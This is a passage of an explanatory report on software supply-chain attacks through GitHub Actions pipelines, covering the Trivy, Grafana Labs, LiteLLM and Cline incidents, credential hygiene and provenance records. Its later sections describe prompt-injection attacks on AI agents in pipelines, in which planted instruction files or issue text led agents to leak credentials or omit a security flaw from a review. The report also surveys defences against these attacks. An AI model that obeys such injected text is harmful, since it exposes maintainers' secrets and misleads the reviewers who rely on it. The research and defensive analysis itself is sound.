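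The remaining rule is to keep outside code out of privileged runs. Besides the change to its fetching action, GitHub now lets administrators decide who may start workflows and which triggers are allowed. It has also stopped less trusted runs from writing to the shared cache, which holds files that one run saves for later runs. Attackers had used the cache to get from a harmless job into one that publishes releases.

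These measures depend on the pipeline being able to tell outside code from inside code. Some projects will opt out of the new default because they want tests on strangers' proposals to have access to a real service. Packages are also outside code, and builds need them. The next major version of npm will stop running packages' installation scripts unless the user approves them, but a package's main code will still run as soon as a test uses it. Stolen credentials defeat the distinction completely, because the pipeline treats a workflow submitted with a developer's valid token as that developer's work.

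Some companies also watch the runner's outgoing traffic, which is how StepSecurity caught the tj-actions attack. Gheist produces no unusual traffic, because the stolen secrets pass through GitHub's own interface.

### What AI agents have changed so far

Most of this is older than coding agents or has nothing to do with them. The SolarWinds intruders were active in 2020, and the dangers of pull_request_target were well documented before prt-scan. Nothing described in the published accounts of Megalodon or Gheist requires AI. An ordinary script with stolen tokens can push thousands of near-identical commits.

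AI has more clearly changed who can carry out an attack that has to be tailored to each target. Using the last prt-scan account, the attacker identified each project's language and test tools and wrote malicious code to suit. Wiz takes this, together with the pace, as a sign that a language model was doing the work. The pace proves little, but the tailored code and the mistakes are better evidence. The attacker used one of the later accounts to add invented files that served no purpose, and at times put a file meant for one programming language into a project written in another. Wiz concluded that the campaign showed "automation, not understanding". Even so, the attacker achieved dozens of break-ins without understanding how GitHub's permissions work, and a more capable model would presumably make fewer of those mistakes.

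Google's threat analysts describe more capable criminals working faster. Coker (2026), in *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, summarises their September report, in which one group used an AI chatbot to build a team of attacking agents. After breaking into an organisation's cloud systems, the group planned, built and carried out a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. An attack that fast could start and finish between a maintainer's daily reviews of proposals.

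On the defending side, the analysts judge that AI assistants have sped up development and that this has likely reduced the scrutiny people give to outside packages. This is plausible because an agent can add a package to a project in seconds, and the reviewer may see only one more line in a long list. StepSecurity similarly says that Megalodon's bot-like commit messages were easy to overlook in busy repositories. A commit from an unfamiliar bot will stand out less as agents make up a larger share of a project's commits.

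Agents have also given thieves more credentials to steal. The Gheist and wfx-loot programs both search for keys to AI services along with the usual cloud passwords, and Coker reports that one criminal group collects such credentials and sells them to others. If a key stolen from an agent also allows pushing code, the thief can start another attack from the repository.

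## Secrets and service accounts held by the pipeline

A pipeline that releases software needs a credential for almost every system it changes. Trivy, the security scanner that hackerbot-claw attacked in February 2026, is typical. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* (2026) reports that Trivy's release workflow could use logins for the registries where the maintainers publish Trivy, the private key that signs its packages, and a GitHub token for a service account called aqua-bot. A pipeline that also deploys software, like the online shop's, needs access to a cloud account as well.

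Anyone who can start a workflow, edit its file or get code to run in one of its jobs can use the credentials that job receives, even without seeing them. That often includes every developer, any agent working with a developer's token, and the maintainers of every outside package in the build. Many more people and agents could therefore misuse the secrets than the administrators who manage them.

Snyk's *Trivy GitHub Actions Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) explains that code inside a job is dangerous because the runner decrypts the workflow's secrets when the job runs and holds them in memory, where other code on the same runner can read them.

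How much a thief gains depends partly on how long the stolen credential lasts. A thief can steal a long-lived token from one careless pipeline run and wait weeks for a good moment to use it, but has to use a short-lived one almost immediately.

### The Trivy cascade

Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, used aqua-bot's long-lived token in at least 33 workflows across its GitHub organisation. BoostSecurity infers from the attacker's later actions that the token could write to several repositories. One Trivy workflow, dating from October 2025, also ran outside contributors' code under the risky pull_request_target trigger. BoostSecurity's scanner flagged it on 29 November, three months before the attack.

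Shortly after midnight UTC on 27 February, an account named MegaGame10418 opened a pull request on Trivy, pushed code that read secrets from the runner's memory, and closed the pull request within about a minute. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* (2026) concludes that the attacker most likely received the aqua-bot account's token within the next nine minutes. The next day, aqua-bot created branches named with the same pair of emoji that hackerbot-claw used in its pull requests, which strongly suggests that the person behind hackerbot-claw had the token.

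At first the attacker made no effort to hide. According to Snyk, the attacker temporarily made the Trivy repository private, deleted many past releases, and published a malicious version of Trivy's extension for the code editor VS Code. The extension tried to misuse AI coding agents on developers' machines. The attacker also took more credentials from the pipeline. Aqua disclosed the breach on 1 March and began replacing its credentials.

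The attacker still had access after the credentials were replaced, though it isn't clear exactly how. Aqua Security concedes in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that the replacement was "not fully comprehensive" and left some stolen credentials valid. BoostSecurity, writing soon after the second attack, thought that nobody had replaced aqua-bot's token. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) describes another possibility, which is that the team revoked the credentials over a few days rather than all at once, so an attacker with one valid token could have used it to steal the replacements. A better inventory would have kept the team from missing credentials, but it would not have prevented the theft of replacements, because an intruder who is still inside the system can steal new secrets even if the team replaces every credential on a perfect list.

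On 19 March at 17:43 UTC, the attacker used aqua-bot to start Trivy's release automation, which built and published a malicious version of the scanner. The attacker also moved 76 of the 77 version tags on Trivy's GitHub action to malicious commits, by Aqua's count (BoostSecurity and Snyk count 75 of 76). More than 10,000 workflows referred to that action. The malicious code stole secrets before running the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected. Aqua's maintainers took about 12 hours to restore all the tags.

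The attacker also used aqua-bot to delete the GitHub discussion of the first breach, where people might have connected the two attacks. On 22 March, after Aqua thought it had contained the attack, the attacker published two more malicious Trivy images and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public.

The attack does not seem to have affected Aqua's paid products. Aqua builds them in a separate system that shares no repositories, secrets or signing keys with the open-source project, and it adds new Trivy code only after a delay and a security review. Aqua, working with an outside incident-response firm, found no sign that the attacker had reached that system.

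### The later victims

Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces a campaign from Trivy to npm packages, then to Checkmarx's KICS scanner, and then to the Python packages LiteLLM on 24 March and Telnyx on 27 March.

Researchers attribute the campaign to a criminal group called TeamPCP, partly because the malware was labelled with that name. Aqua notes that the label could be a false flag but finds the attribution plausible on technical grounds. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) quotes the journalist Andy Greenberg, who says the group used credentials stolen through one poisoned tool to poison the next. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged after months of software supply-chain chaos* (Otto, 2026) puts the number of compromised organisations at more than 1,000. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain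 hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that Australian police charged two alleged members in August.

The attack on LiteLLM probably began with the compromise of Trivy, but this is unconfirmed. LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets software call models from many AI companies through one interface. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains that every step of LiteLLM's pipeline shared one environment, which held long-lived passwords for publishing new versions. One step ran Trivy without fixing its version, so a compromised Trivy could read the publishing passwords, which a scanner never needs. The attacker apparently bypassed the pipeline and uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the main registry for Python code. They stayed available for about 40 minutes.

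This explanation fits the timing and the setup well, but Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, call it their current understanding. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says only that the company believes Trivy was the source, and LiteLLM hired Mandiant to confirm it. The advisory text in Safety's *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) presents the link as fact without evidence, and LiteLLM was still hedging two days later.

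Although the window was short, the two versions may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, according to *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, August 2026). This doesn't mean that anyone used the credentials.

### Was hackerbot-claw an AI agent?

The public evidence doesn't settle this. The claim comes mainly from the account's own profile, which also included a request for cryptocurrency donations (StepSecurity, 2026), so whoever wrote it had something to gain from attention. Pillar Security's *Hackerbot-Claw* (2026) lists the AI model as "claimed", and Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, calls the account "autonomous or semi-autonomous".

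Other sources are less cautious. Datadog (2026), one of the targets, describes hackerbot-claw as an AI agent, and Robinson called the campaign autonomous while it was still going on. BoostSecurity writes that the attacker used an AI agent called openclaw but offers no proof.

Cohen counts seven techniques across 14 pull requests and two malicious extension releases, in about 37 hours of activity. An agent, or a person with some scripts and a chatbot, could easily have done that. Showing that a model chose the targets and wrote the attacks would take something like its logs.

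It is also unclear whether hackerbot-claw stole the Trivy token. Snyk attributes the theft to it, but in BoostSecurity's timeline, MegaGame10418 used a short script based on a published technique to steal the token about five hours before hackerbot-claw's campaign began. A Trivy maintainer concluded from the audit logs that the same attacker was probably behind both accounts. If so, that attacker may have used an agent for some of the campaign and a simple script for the most important theft.

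### Grafana Labs

Two months after the Trivy attack, a similar theft at Grafana Labs, which makes open-source software for monitoring computer systems, led to a ransom demand. On 11 May 2026, malicious code from compromised TanStack packages, which JavaScript developers use, ran on the company's self-hosted runners and leaked credentials. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes the next month in unusual detail.

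Grafana Labs replaced the credentials it thought were affected but missed one. On 14 May an attacker used a bot account, grafana-delivery-bot, to make the first malicious commit. About six hours later the attacker began copying the company's repositories, and eventually took all of them. The security team learned of the theft on 16 May, when it discovered that someone was demanding a ransom to keep the code private, and the company did not pay.

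Most of the company's code is public. The private repositories held internal tools, some features of its cloud service, and business records that included contact names and email addresses.

Within four hours of confirming the breach, the company had suspended all GitHub applications, which are programs with their own permissions on its repositories. On 18 May it froze all non-critical code changes and deployments. Engineers audited 280 GitHub applications, removing several and cutting the permissions of others, and scanned 1,200 repositories for tampering. They carried out 1,500 security reviews of pull requests, and another 2,300 on a single critical repository to look for unauthorised changes. After eight days the company began to lift the freeze, one repository at a time. The whole engineering department spent a week on security work.

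Grafana Labs found no unauthorised access to customers' production systems and no effect on its cloud platform. Mandiant independently searched the company's logs and found no evidence of tampering in public repositories or in the production code delivered to users. Mandiant's finding is narrower than the company's statement that its codebase was not altered. The timeline lists malicious commits and the reversion by engineers of changes made through the compromised applications. The attacker evidently made some changes, but apparently none that reached customers.

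Both sides of the argument about propose-only agents can cite this case. Those who think a pipeline only moves the risk can point out that one forgotten bot credential gave an outsider the company's entire source code. The breach also held up ordinary deployments for more than a week, which is a drawback of sending every change through one system. Supporters of the separation can point out that the attacker was inside the company's GitHub environment for more than two days without reaching production.

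The second argument would be stronger if it were clear that the attacker had tried to reach production. Someone who plans to demand a ransom for source code only needs to copy it. The case shows that a pipeline breach need not become a production breach, but it is weaker evidence of how well the barrier would withstand a determined attempt.

### An agent platform with an owner's token

The attacks on Trivy and Grafana Labs would have worked the same way if neither company had used agents, but LiteLLM's second breach, in October 2026, began with a system built for its agents. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace it to an experimental platform whose agents opened pull requests. The platform needed a GitHub token to do this, and LiteLLM had given it one that belonged to the owner of its GitHub organisation, with all the owner's permissions.

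On 27 May a configuration file containing the platform's master key was added to a public repository. The team quickly noticed, removed the file and marked the key for revocation, but never revoked it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to access the platform and steal the owner's token. The attacker then pushed workflows to branches of internal repositories, as in the Gheist campaign, and collected more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.

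The attacker next tried to change the release system so that it would fetch a package from a malicious repository. LiteLLM strictly limited who could approve changes to that system, and the attacker could not get this one approved, so they used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions. A release normally also needed approval from an account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed that rule to let any two engineers start and approve a release, and the attacker had two engineers' tokens. Jensen and Wang note that someone with an owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.

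On 21 October, LiteLLM's own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version (LiteLLM, 2026). Wiz estimated that users downloaded it about 49,000 times (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models they could use.

In Jensen and Wang's account, the agents were supposed only to propose changes, but the platform they ran on held a token that could approve changes, remove protections and reach every repository. Nothing in their account suggests that an agent misbehaved. Anyone assessing such an arrangement therefore has to look at the platform's credentials as well as the agent's. GitHub limits the token of the shop's Copilot agent, but a team that builds its own platform has to set such limits itself.

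### What shorter and narrower credentials can do

People at all three companies knew about a leak and set out to fix it, but the fix was incomplete, so an attacker got in or got back in.

| Company | Credentials exposed | Later attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aqua Security | 27 February | 19 March | 20 days |
| Grafana Labs | 11 May | 14 May | 2.5 days |
| LiteLLM | 27 May | 10 October | 136 days |

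A credential that expired after an hour would have been useless by the time of the later attack. This is the best argument for short-lived tokens, and Aqua, Grafana Labs and LiteLLM have all been moving towards them.

A short lifetime doesn't protect a token from malicious code running in the same job. The code can read the token from the runner's memory and use it before it expires. If the job has permission to request tokens, the code can often request one too, because the provider checks which workflow the request comes from but cannot tell which program inside the job sent it. A few minutes are enough to publish a package or create a new long-lived key, either of which will remain after the stolen token expires. If the malicious code runs again in the next job, it can take that job's token too.

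The remedy is to keep untrusted code and powerful credentials in separate jobs. After the March breach, LiteLLM planned to run its unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing in four isolated environments, so that a poisoned scanner would have no access to publishing credentials. Isolation helps less if the malicious code is in the build itself, because the publishing job will publish whatever the build produces. These changes also did not stop the October attacker, who did not need to steal a publishing password because they could make the pipeline publish for them.

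Limiting what each credential can do is a separate measure that reduces the damage from a leak. Suppose that each of 33 workflows has a hypothetical 1% chance of running malicious code in a given year, independently of the others. If all 33 use the same token, the chance that it leaks during the year is 1 − 0.99³³, or about 28%. Giving each workflow its own token doesn't change the chance that at least one token leaks, but the thief then usually gets the permissions of one workflow instead of all 33. Snyk recommends tokens limited to single repositories for this reason.

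Managing many narrow, short-lived tokens by hand would be tedious, so some companies use a token broker, a service that keeps the powerful credential and issues weaker ones on request. A workflow proves its identity to the broker, which checks what the workflow is allowed to do and returns a short-lived token with only those permissions. During its freeze, Grafana Labs let a repository resume normal work only after engineers had fully reviewed it and moved it to the broker.

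A broker moves powerful credentials out of dozens of workflows and into one service that a security team can watch closely. But this concentrates risk, since anyone who takes over the broker can issue tokens for everything it serves. The broker also has to trust the workflow that makes the request, so malicious code inside an approved job can obtain whatever that job is entitled to.

### Replacing credentials after a breach

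Snyk advises teams to replace all the credentials at once, or as close to it as they can. They should assume that an attacker has taken everything the compromised environment could reach, and check that the old credentials have stopped working. A team can easily test the new key, see that the pipeline runs again and forget that the old key is still valid.

Teams have good reason to hesitate before revoking a credential, because doing so breaks everything that depends on it. If Aqua had revoked aqua-bot's token before preparing a replacement, at least 33 workflows might have failed. Replacing credentials gradually keeps the pipeline running, but it gives an intruder who still has access time to collect the new ones.

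Both Grafana Labs and LiteLLM accepted the disruption the second time. Grafana Labs took about 30 hours after confirming the breach to replace or suspend every credential the attacker might have reached, even though it had already shut off all its GitHub applications. LiteLLM removed every member of its GitHub organisation except one trusted account and began revoking all tokens for its internal systems and suppliers.

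GitGuardian (2026) argues that incomplete cleanup turns a single breach into a campaign, and that a team needs to know in advance what each credential unlocks. GitGuardian sells tools for this work, but the three cases support its argument. Short-lived tokens reduce the cleanup because expired credentials don't need to be revoked. The team still has to replace the broker's own key and any password for an outside service that doesn't offer short-lived credentials. It also has to remove the intruder's code from the runners before issuing any new credentials.

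## AI agents that run inside the pipeline

An organisation can keep its coding agents out of production and still run another agent inside the pipeline that deploys there. Busy projects use agents to sort new issues (bug reports and requests from users), review pull requests and repair broken builds. A workflow that includes such an agent as a step is called an agentic workflow. The agent runs on the pipeline's runner, with whatever token and secrets the workflow gives it.

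An issue-sorting agent on a public project starts when a stranger opens an issue, and it reads what the stranger wrote, so a prompt injection can reach it without anyone in the organisation doing anything. The online shop's Copilot agent, by contrast, starts when a developer gives it a task, and it works in its own environment.

These workflows are common. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 search of GitHub that found roughly 30,300 workflow files referring to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 to Google's Gemini CLI Action. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, describes the danger of agents in pipelines as "confused deputy at scale" in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*.

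### How a stranger's text gets through

*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) named the flaw agentic workflow injection. It occurs when text that an outsider controls enters an agent's prompt and changes what the agent, or a later step, does with the workflow's authority. The text can be ordinary English, whereas older injection attacks on workflows needed text that a computer would execute as code.

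The flaw takes two forms. In the prompt-to-agent pattern, the attacker's text reaches an agent that has tools, such as a shell or the ability to edit files, and the agent uses them to do what the attacker wants. In the prompt-to-script pattern, the model only writes an answer, but a later step acts on that answer without checking it.

A workflow in OpenAI's Codex repository used an AI agent to label new issues. It put each issue's title and description into the agent's prompt and asked for suitable labels, and another job then applied the labels named in the agent's answer. An outsider could open an issue to try to steer the agent or shape the answer that the other job used. A wrong label does little harm, but *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) describes chaining an injection in this workflow with other weaknesses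 towards the release of the Codex package.

### How many workflows have the flaw

Wang and colleagues first examined 1,033 AI-assisted actions, the ready-made steps that workflows call, to find out how common the problem is. Of these, 453 accept a prompt and 371 pass a model's output to later steps. Only 21 explicitly restrict who can trigger them. For the rest, whoever writes the workflow has to add that restriction.

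The researchers then built a program that marks every piece of text an outsider could write and follows it through a workflow, including through a model's answer. They ran it on 13,392 agentic workflows from 10,792 repositories. It reported 519 flaws, and they confirmed 496 by hand, or about 3.7 per 100 workflows. Of these, 343 were new. Others had already reported the remaining 153, but nobody had fixed them.

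The attacker in this study is an outsider or a contributor with few privileges who can open issues, propose changes or post comments. The attacker cannot edit workflow files, repository settings, protected branches or secrets, and has not broken into GitHub, the runner, the AI company or a maintainer's account.

A confirmed flaw is one the researchers judged an outsider could exploit, not an observed attack. It also doesn't show that a particular model would obey the injected text, because the program treats any answer to a prompt containing outside text as possibly under outside influence. Some flaws could be hard to exploit for reasons a workflow file doesn't reveal, such as a missing secret. The program also misses some real flaws. The researchers checked 400 alerts that only other tools had raised and found 13 real flaws among them.

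Most of the confirmed flaws do not involve an agent with tools. Of the 496 flaws, 419 fit the prompt-to-script pattern and 103 fit the prompt-to-agent pattern, with 26 counted in both. GitHub's ai-inference action, which sends a prompt to a model and returns text, appears in 393 of them. Taking tools away from agents would therefore leave most of these flaws in place.

Defaults also seem to matter a great deal. The ai-inference action has no control over who may trigger it and appears in 795 of the workflows. The 393 flaws amount to about half that number. The Claude Code Action has such a control and appears in 5,212 workflows, with 13 confirmed flaws, or about 0.25%. People use the two actions for different jobs, so the control can't explain the whole difference. But workflow authors rarely add protection themselves. The program found 881 workflows in which outside text could reach something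 dangerous if nothing restricted who could start the agent. An effective restriction protected 362 of them. It was built into the action in 335 workflows and written by the workflow's author in only 56, with 29 workflows having both.

The researchers prioritized 187 previously unknown flaws in repositories that looked active. For 102 of these, they found no private way to report a vulnerability, so they withheld the details and asked the maintainers to set one up. They formally reported the other 85 and received 26 replies. Maintainers accepted or fixed 24 of the flaws. Seven of the 26 workflows discussed in the replies have the same file name, summary.yml, which suggests that they were copied from a template.

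### Attacks seen so far

There is much less evidence of real attacks. Microsoft (2026) reports prompt injection attempts in public repositories that use AI workflows from several vendors. In one attempt, someone disguised an attack as a feature request on a copy of a well-known documentation project. The issue-handling bot followed the request and prepared a harmful change to a documentation page, although the requester had no write access. Microsoft believes the person was using the copy to test what works. A maintainer would still have had to merge the change, unless the project merged such changes automatically.

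The best-documented case of harm is Clinejection, the compromise of the open-source coding agent Cline. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the company added a workflow on 21 December 2025 in which Claude sorted incoming issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands on the runner.

Cline had limited the issue-sorting workflow's token to reading the repository and writing to issues, so it could not change code. But the workflow shared a cache with the nightly release workflow, which held the publishing credentials. Someone who took control of an issue-sorting run could reach those credentials by tampering with the cache.

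The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026. In *Clinejection*, he lists several further attempts to reach the company before he published the flaw on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes of publication and began to replace its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Staff then checked an npm page that showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one. The next day an anonymous person told Khan that they had working Cline credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked every old token.

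On 17 February somebody used the remaining token to publish a new version of Cline's command-line program. The only change was that it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent that users had not asked for. According to times reproduced in the AI Incident Database, StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release about 14 minutes after it appeared. Cline took about eight hours to replace it. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of 4,000 downloads.

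The GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) rates the incident as low severity. That rating seems fair for an unwanted copy of OpenClaw, but the thief could have used the same token to send those users malware.

The issue title was probably the cause, but nobody has shown this, though LWN's headline treats it as proven. Cline's account explains how an attacker could have got from an issue to the token, but doesn't establish that the thief did. Khan noticed odd failures in the nightly release runs between 31 January and 3 February, which are consistent with a tampered cache. Khan called the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but said this was unclear.

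Cline has since stopped using the cache in workflows that handle release credentials, and it now publishes to npm with short-lived tokens.

### Tests on live workflows

The study of 13,392 workflows does not show how often real agents obey injected text. Isbarov and colleagues tested this with GitInject, a program that creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs a real agentic workflow, submits an issue or pull request containing an attack, lets GitHub run the workflow, examines the result and deletes the repository. They tried eleven attacks on five workflows, built on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and ran each attack five times. All the workflows ran without a maintainer's approval.

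Tests on live repositories revealed successful attacks that simulations missed. The researchers also ran 69 attack attempts through three existing test programs that simulate an agent's tools. Fourteen of the attempts succeeded on GitHub. The best simulator missed ten of those, and the other two missed all fourteen, mainly because a simulated runner doesn't contain the credentials exposed on a real one.

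At least one serious attack worked against every provider's agent. Success depended heavily on where the attacker put the text. When it was in the description of an issue or pull request, six of the nine models resisted every attack in the main comparison. When it was in an instruction file, both of the attacks tried succeeded against seven of the nine. Many projects keep such a file, often named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, to give agents standing guidance. When an agent reviews a stranger's code, the runner fetches the proposed version of the project, including any instruction file the stranger has added, and the agent loads that file as guidance from the project's owner.

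Some of these attacks made the agent reveal a credential, while others only changed its judgement. In one of those, the pull request contained a subtle security flaw and an instruction file saying that a separate team reviewed code of that kind. Claude's review didn't mention the flaw, though it had done so without the file. The two instruction-file attacks on Claude also worked in all five runs on GitLab and on Hugging Face, two other code-hosting platforms.

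Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both instruction-file attacks, so the model matters as well as the workflow. But each attack was run only five times, and Isbarov and colleagues calculate that an attack that failed all five times could still have a success rate as high as 43%. They also changed the trigger in Google's workflow to one that makes secrets available to strangers' pull requests, reasoning plausibly that projects that want automatic reviews of outside contributions would use it. The theft of Google's API key depended on this change, so it would not have worked against a project that kept the original trigger.

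### Why telling the agent to ignore injected text is weak protection

Many of the vulnerable workflows that Wang and colleagues found relied on a sentence in the prompt telling the agent to ignore injected instructions. The researchers did not count such a sentence as protection. The warning and the attack are both text in the same prompt, and nothing outside the model enforces the warning.

A warning in the prompt that everything in a pull request is untrusted is even less effective when the pull request includes an instruction file. The software around the model presents the stranger's file as the owner's guidance, and the model may be unable to tell that the owner didn't write it.

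A warning in the agent's instructions may still stop some attacks. Microsoft recommends one as an extra layer of defense that blocks simple attempts and makes the agent more predictable. But attackers can keep trying. As an invented example, suppose an agent with such a warning obeys 1% of differently worded attacks, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Opening 100 issues takes an attacker almost no effort, though a maintainer might notice them.

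### Limits that the pipeline can enforce

Isbarov and colleagues tested several defences that do not depend on the model's judgement. They tried each against nine attacks that arrive by pull request, and ran five ordinary review tasks to check that the agent could still do its job.

| Defence | Attacks that still worked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Don't leave the GitHub token on the runner's disk | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
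| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove Markdown files, including instruction files | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Token, tool and Markdown measures together | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Run the agent only for trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Token, tool and Markdown measures, trusted authors only | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |

Limiting who can start the agent worked best. It blocked all nine attacks, but partly because they all came from people outside the trusted list. It would not help if a harmful instruction file had already been merged. It also denies automatic reviews to newcomers, whose contributions are often the reason a project wanted them. According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, in GitHub's own system for agentic workflows, a pull request from someone's copy of a repository can't start the agent unless the project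 allows it. A project can also have a maintainer approve each run, which blocks these attacks if the maintainer recognises them and refuses.

Keeping the GitHub token off the runner's disk had no measured downside, so there is little reason not to do it. Making a token read-only is also sensible, but the Cline case shows that this can offer little protection when the workflow shares a cache with one that has more permissions. Keeping secrets from the agent can also be harder than it looks. In April 2026 Microsoft found that the Claude Code Action kept secrets from the shell commands Claude ran but not from its separate file-reading tool. Anthropic fixed this within a week.

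Letting the agent advise but not merge did not stop any of the nine attacks from reaching its original goal. It did prevent the agent from merging a bad change by itself, which matters for production, but a person who relied on a misleading review might still merge the change.

GitHub's design goes further by separating reading from writing. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that an agent will try to read, change and send things it shouldn't, so the agent runs in an isolated container with a firewall and no secrets. A separate program holds the key for the AI model and forwards the agent's requests to the model. The agent can read from GitHub but can only request changes. After it finishes, other jobs check these change requests. They allow only the kinds of change the workflow's author listed, up to a set number (three pull requests, for example), and remove secrets and unwanted links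 from the text.

This amounts to a small propose-only arrangement inside the pipeline, and it depends on its gates in the same way. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* explains that a project can configure the later jobs to merge pull requests automatically, so separate jobs do not guarantee that a person reviews them. GitHub has not published measurements of how many attacks the design stops.

A fixed format for the agent's output is the most direct defence against the prompt-to-script pattern. In the Codex labelling workflow, the second job could accept only labels from a list that the maintainers had written. An outsider who fully controlled the agent's answer could then use that job only to choose the wrong label. Wang and colleagues recommend such lists, and also suggest giving the agent an issue's number instead of pasting its text into the prompt, so that the agent fetches the text through a restricted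 command. The list seems the stronger defence, because an agent that fetches the text still reads the outsider's words. Neither study measured the effect of fixed formats, and they help less when the output has to be free text, as in a code review.

An agent can also leak information through free text, even when its writes are tightly controlled. Levi's *GitLost* describes how researchers at Noma Security got an agent in GitHub's hardened system to reveal the contents of private repositories. They posted an issue in a public repository of the same organisation, and the agent replied with a public comment, which it had permission to write. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agent could read repositories across the whole organisation, and that no use of the flaw outside the demonstration has been confirmed.

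Microsoft recommends the Agents Rule of Two, which would have excluded this setup. Under the rule, an agentic workflow may do at most two of three things: process untrusted text, have access to sensitive systems or secrets, and change things or communicate with the outside. An issue-sorting agent has to read strangers' text and is of little use if it cannot reply or apply a label, so its sensitive access usually has to be removed. If the agent in the Noma demonstration had been able to read only the public repository where the issue appeared, it would have had nothing private to post.

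## What signed build records prove and what they do not

Someone who installs a package usually can't tell whether the project's own pipeline built it or an attacker uploaded it with a stolen token, because both kinds of package come from the same registry under the same name. In March 2026, the attacker who put two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI apparently bypassed the project's pipeline.

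Many projects now publish provenance with their packages. Provenance is a record of the source, builder and workflow that produced an artifact, and the pipeline signs it so that users can check it. If they do, some of the harmful changes that enter behind the gates (B in the earlier arithmetic) become easier to detect.

### How a pipeline makes the record and a user checks it

Suppose the online shop's pipeline has just built the invoice program with the agent's two corrected lines. The pipeline computes the artifact's hash, then writes a statement about the artifact, commonly in the format of in-toto, an open-source framework for recording the steps that produce software. An in-toto statement has a subject, which identifies the artifact by its hash, and a predicate, which contains the claims about it. A label gives the type of claim, because the same format also works for test results, vulnerability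 scans and code reviews. Once signed, the statement is called an attestation.

Sigstore, a public signing service, lets the pipeline sign without storing a private key. The run creates a temporary key and presents a short-lived token that proves which repository and workflow the run belongs to. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the temporary key to that workflow. The run then signs the statement and discards the key. Sigstore enters the signature in a public log, so anyone can later confirm that the statement was signed while the certificate was valid.

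In simplified form, the shop's record and the checks on it look like this:

| Part of the record | What the shop's pipeline enters | What a user compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact | The hash of the invoice package | The hash of the file the user received |
| Source | The shop's repository, at the commit that includes the two corrected lines | The repository where the project is really developed |
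| Builder | A runner hosted by GitHub | The build platforms the user has decided to trust |
| Workflow | The release workflow on the main branch | The workflow the project normally uses for releases |
| Signature | A certificate issued to that workflow | The signing service and identity the user expects |

The right-hand column shows the user's policy, and the record gives little protection without it. An attacker can build a malicious package in their own repository and get a valid record for it. A user who checks only that a valid signature exists would accept the package, but would reject it after comparing the source with the expected repository.

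Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out in *Agentic process evidence* that a valid signature shows that a known signer produced a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its claims are true or that the signer included every relevant fact.

Package registries have made these records much more common through trusted publishing. A project tells the registry in advance which workflow may publish its package, and the registry then accepts that workflow's short-lived tokens in place of a stored password. GitHub (2025), which owns npm, made trusted publishing generally available on npm in July 2025, with provenance attached by default for public repositories. Nine months later, an attacker extracted one of these tokens from a runner and used it to publish malware, although GitHub had told developers that the new credentials "cannot be exfiltrated or reused".

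### What the SLSA levels require

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an industry standard that grades how far people can trust build and source records. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, has one set of levels for builds and another for source code (SLSA, 2025).

| Level | Build Track | Source Track |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record shows how the package was built, but it may be unsigned | The project keeps its code in a version control system |
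| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the record | The code host preserves the branch's history and issues a record of how each revision came about |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps signing secrets away from the build's own steps | The code host continuously enforces the organisation's own rules for the branch |
| 4 | Not defined | Two trusted people agree to every change to a protected branch |

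A Build Level 1 record can catch honest mistakes, such as a release built from the wrong commit, but is trivial to forge. Level 2 protects against tampering after the build. SLSA gives the example of Codecov, a code-testing company whose leaked credentials let an attacker upload a malicious file for users to download. A provenance check would have shown that the file didn't come from the expected build. The same check could have exposed the LiteLLM uploads in March if LiteLLM had published such records and its users had required them.

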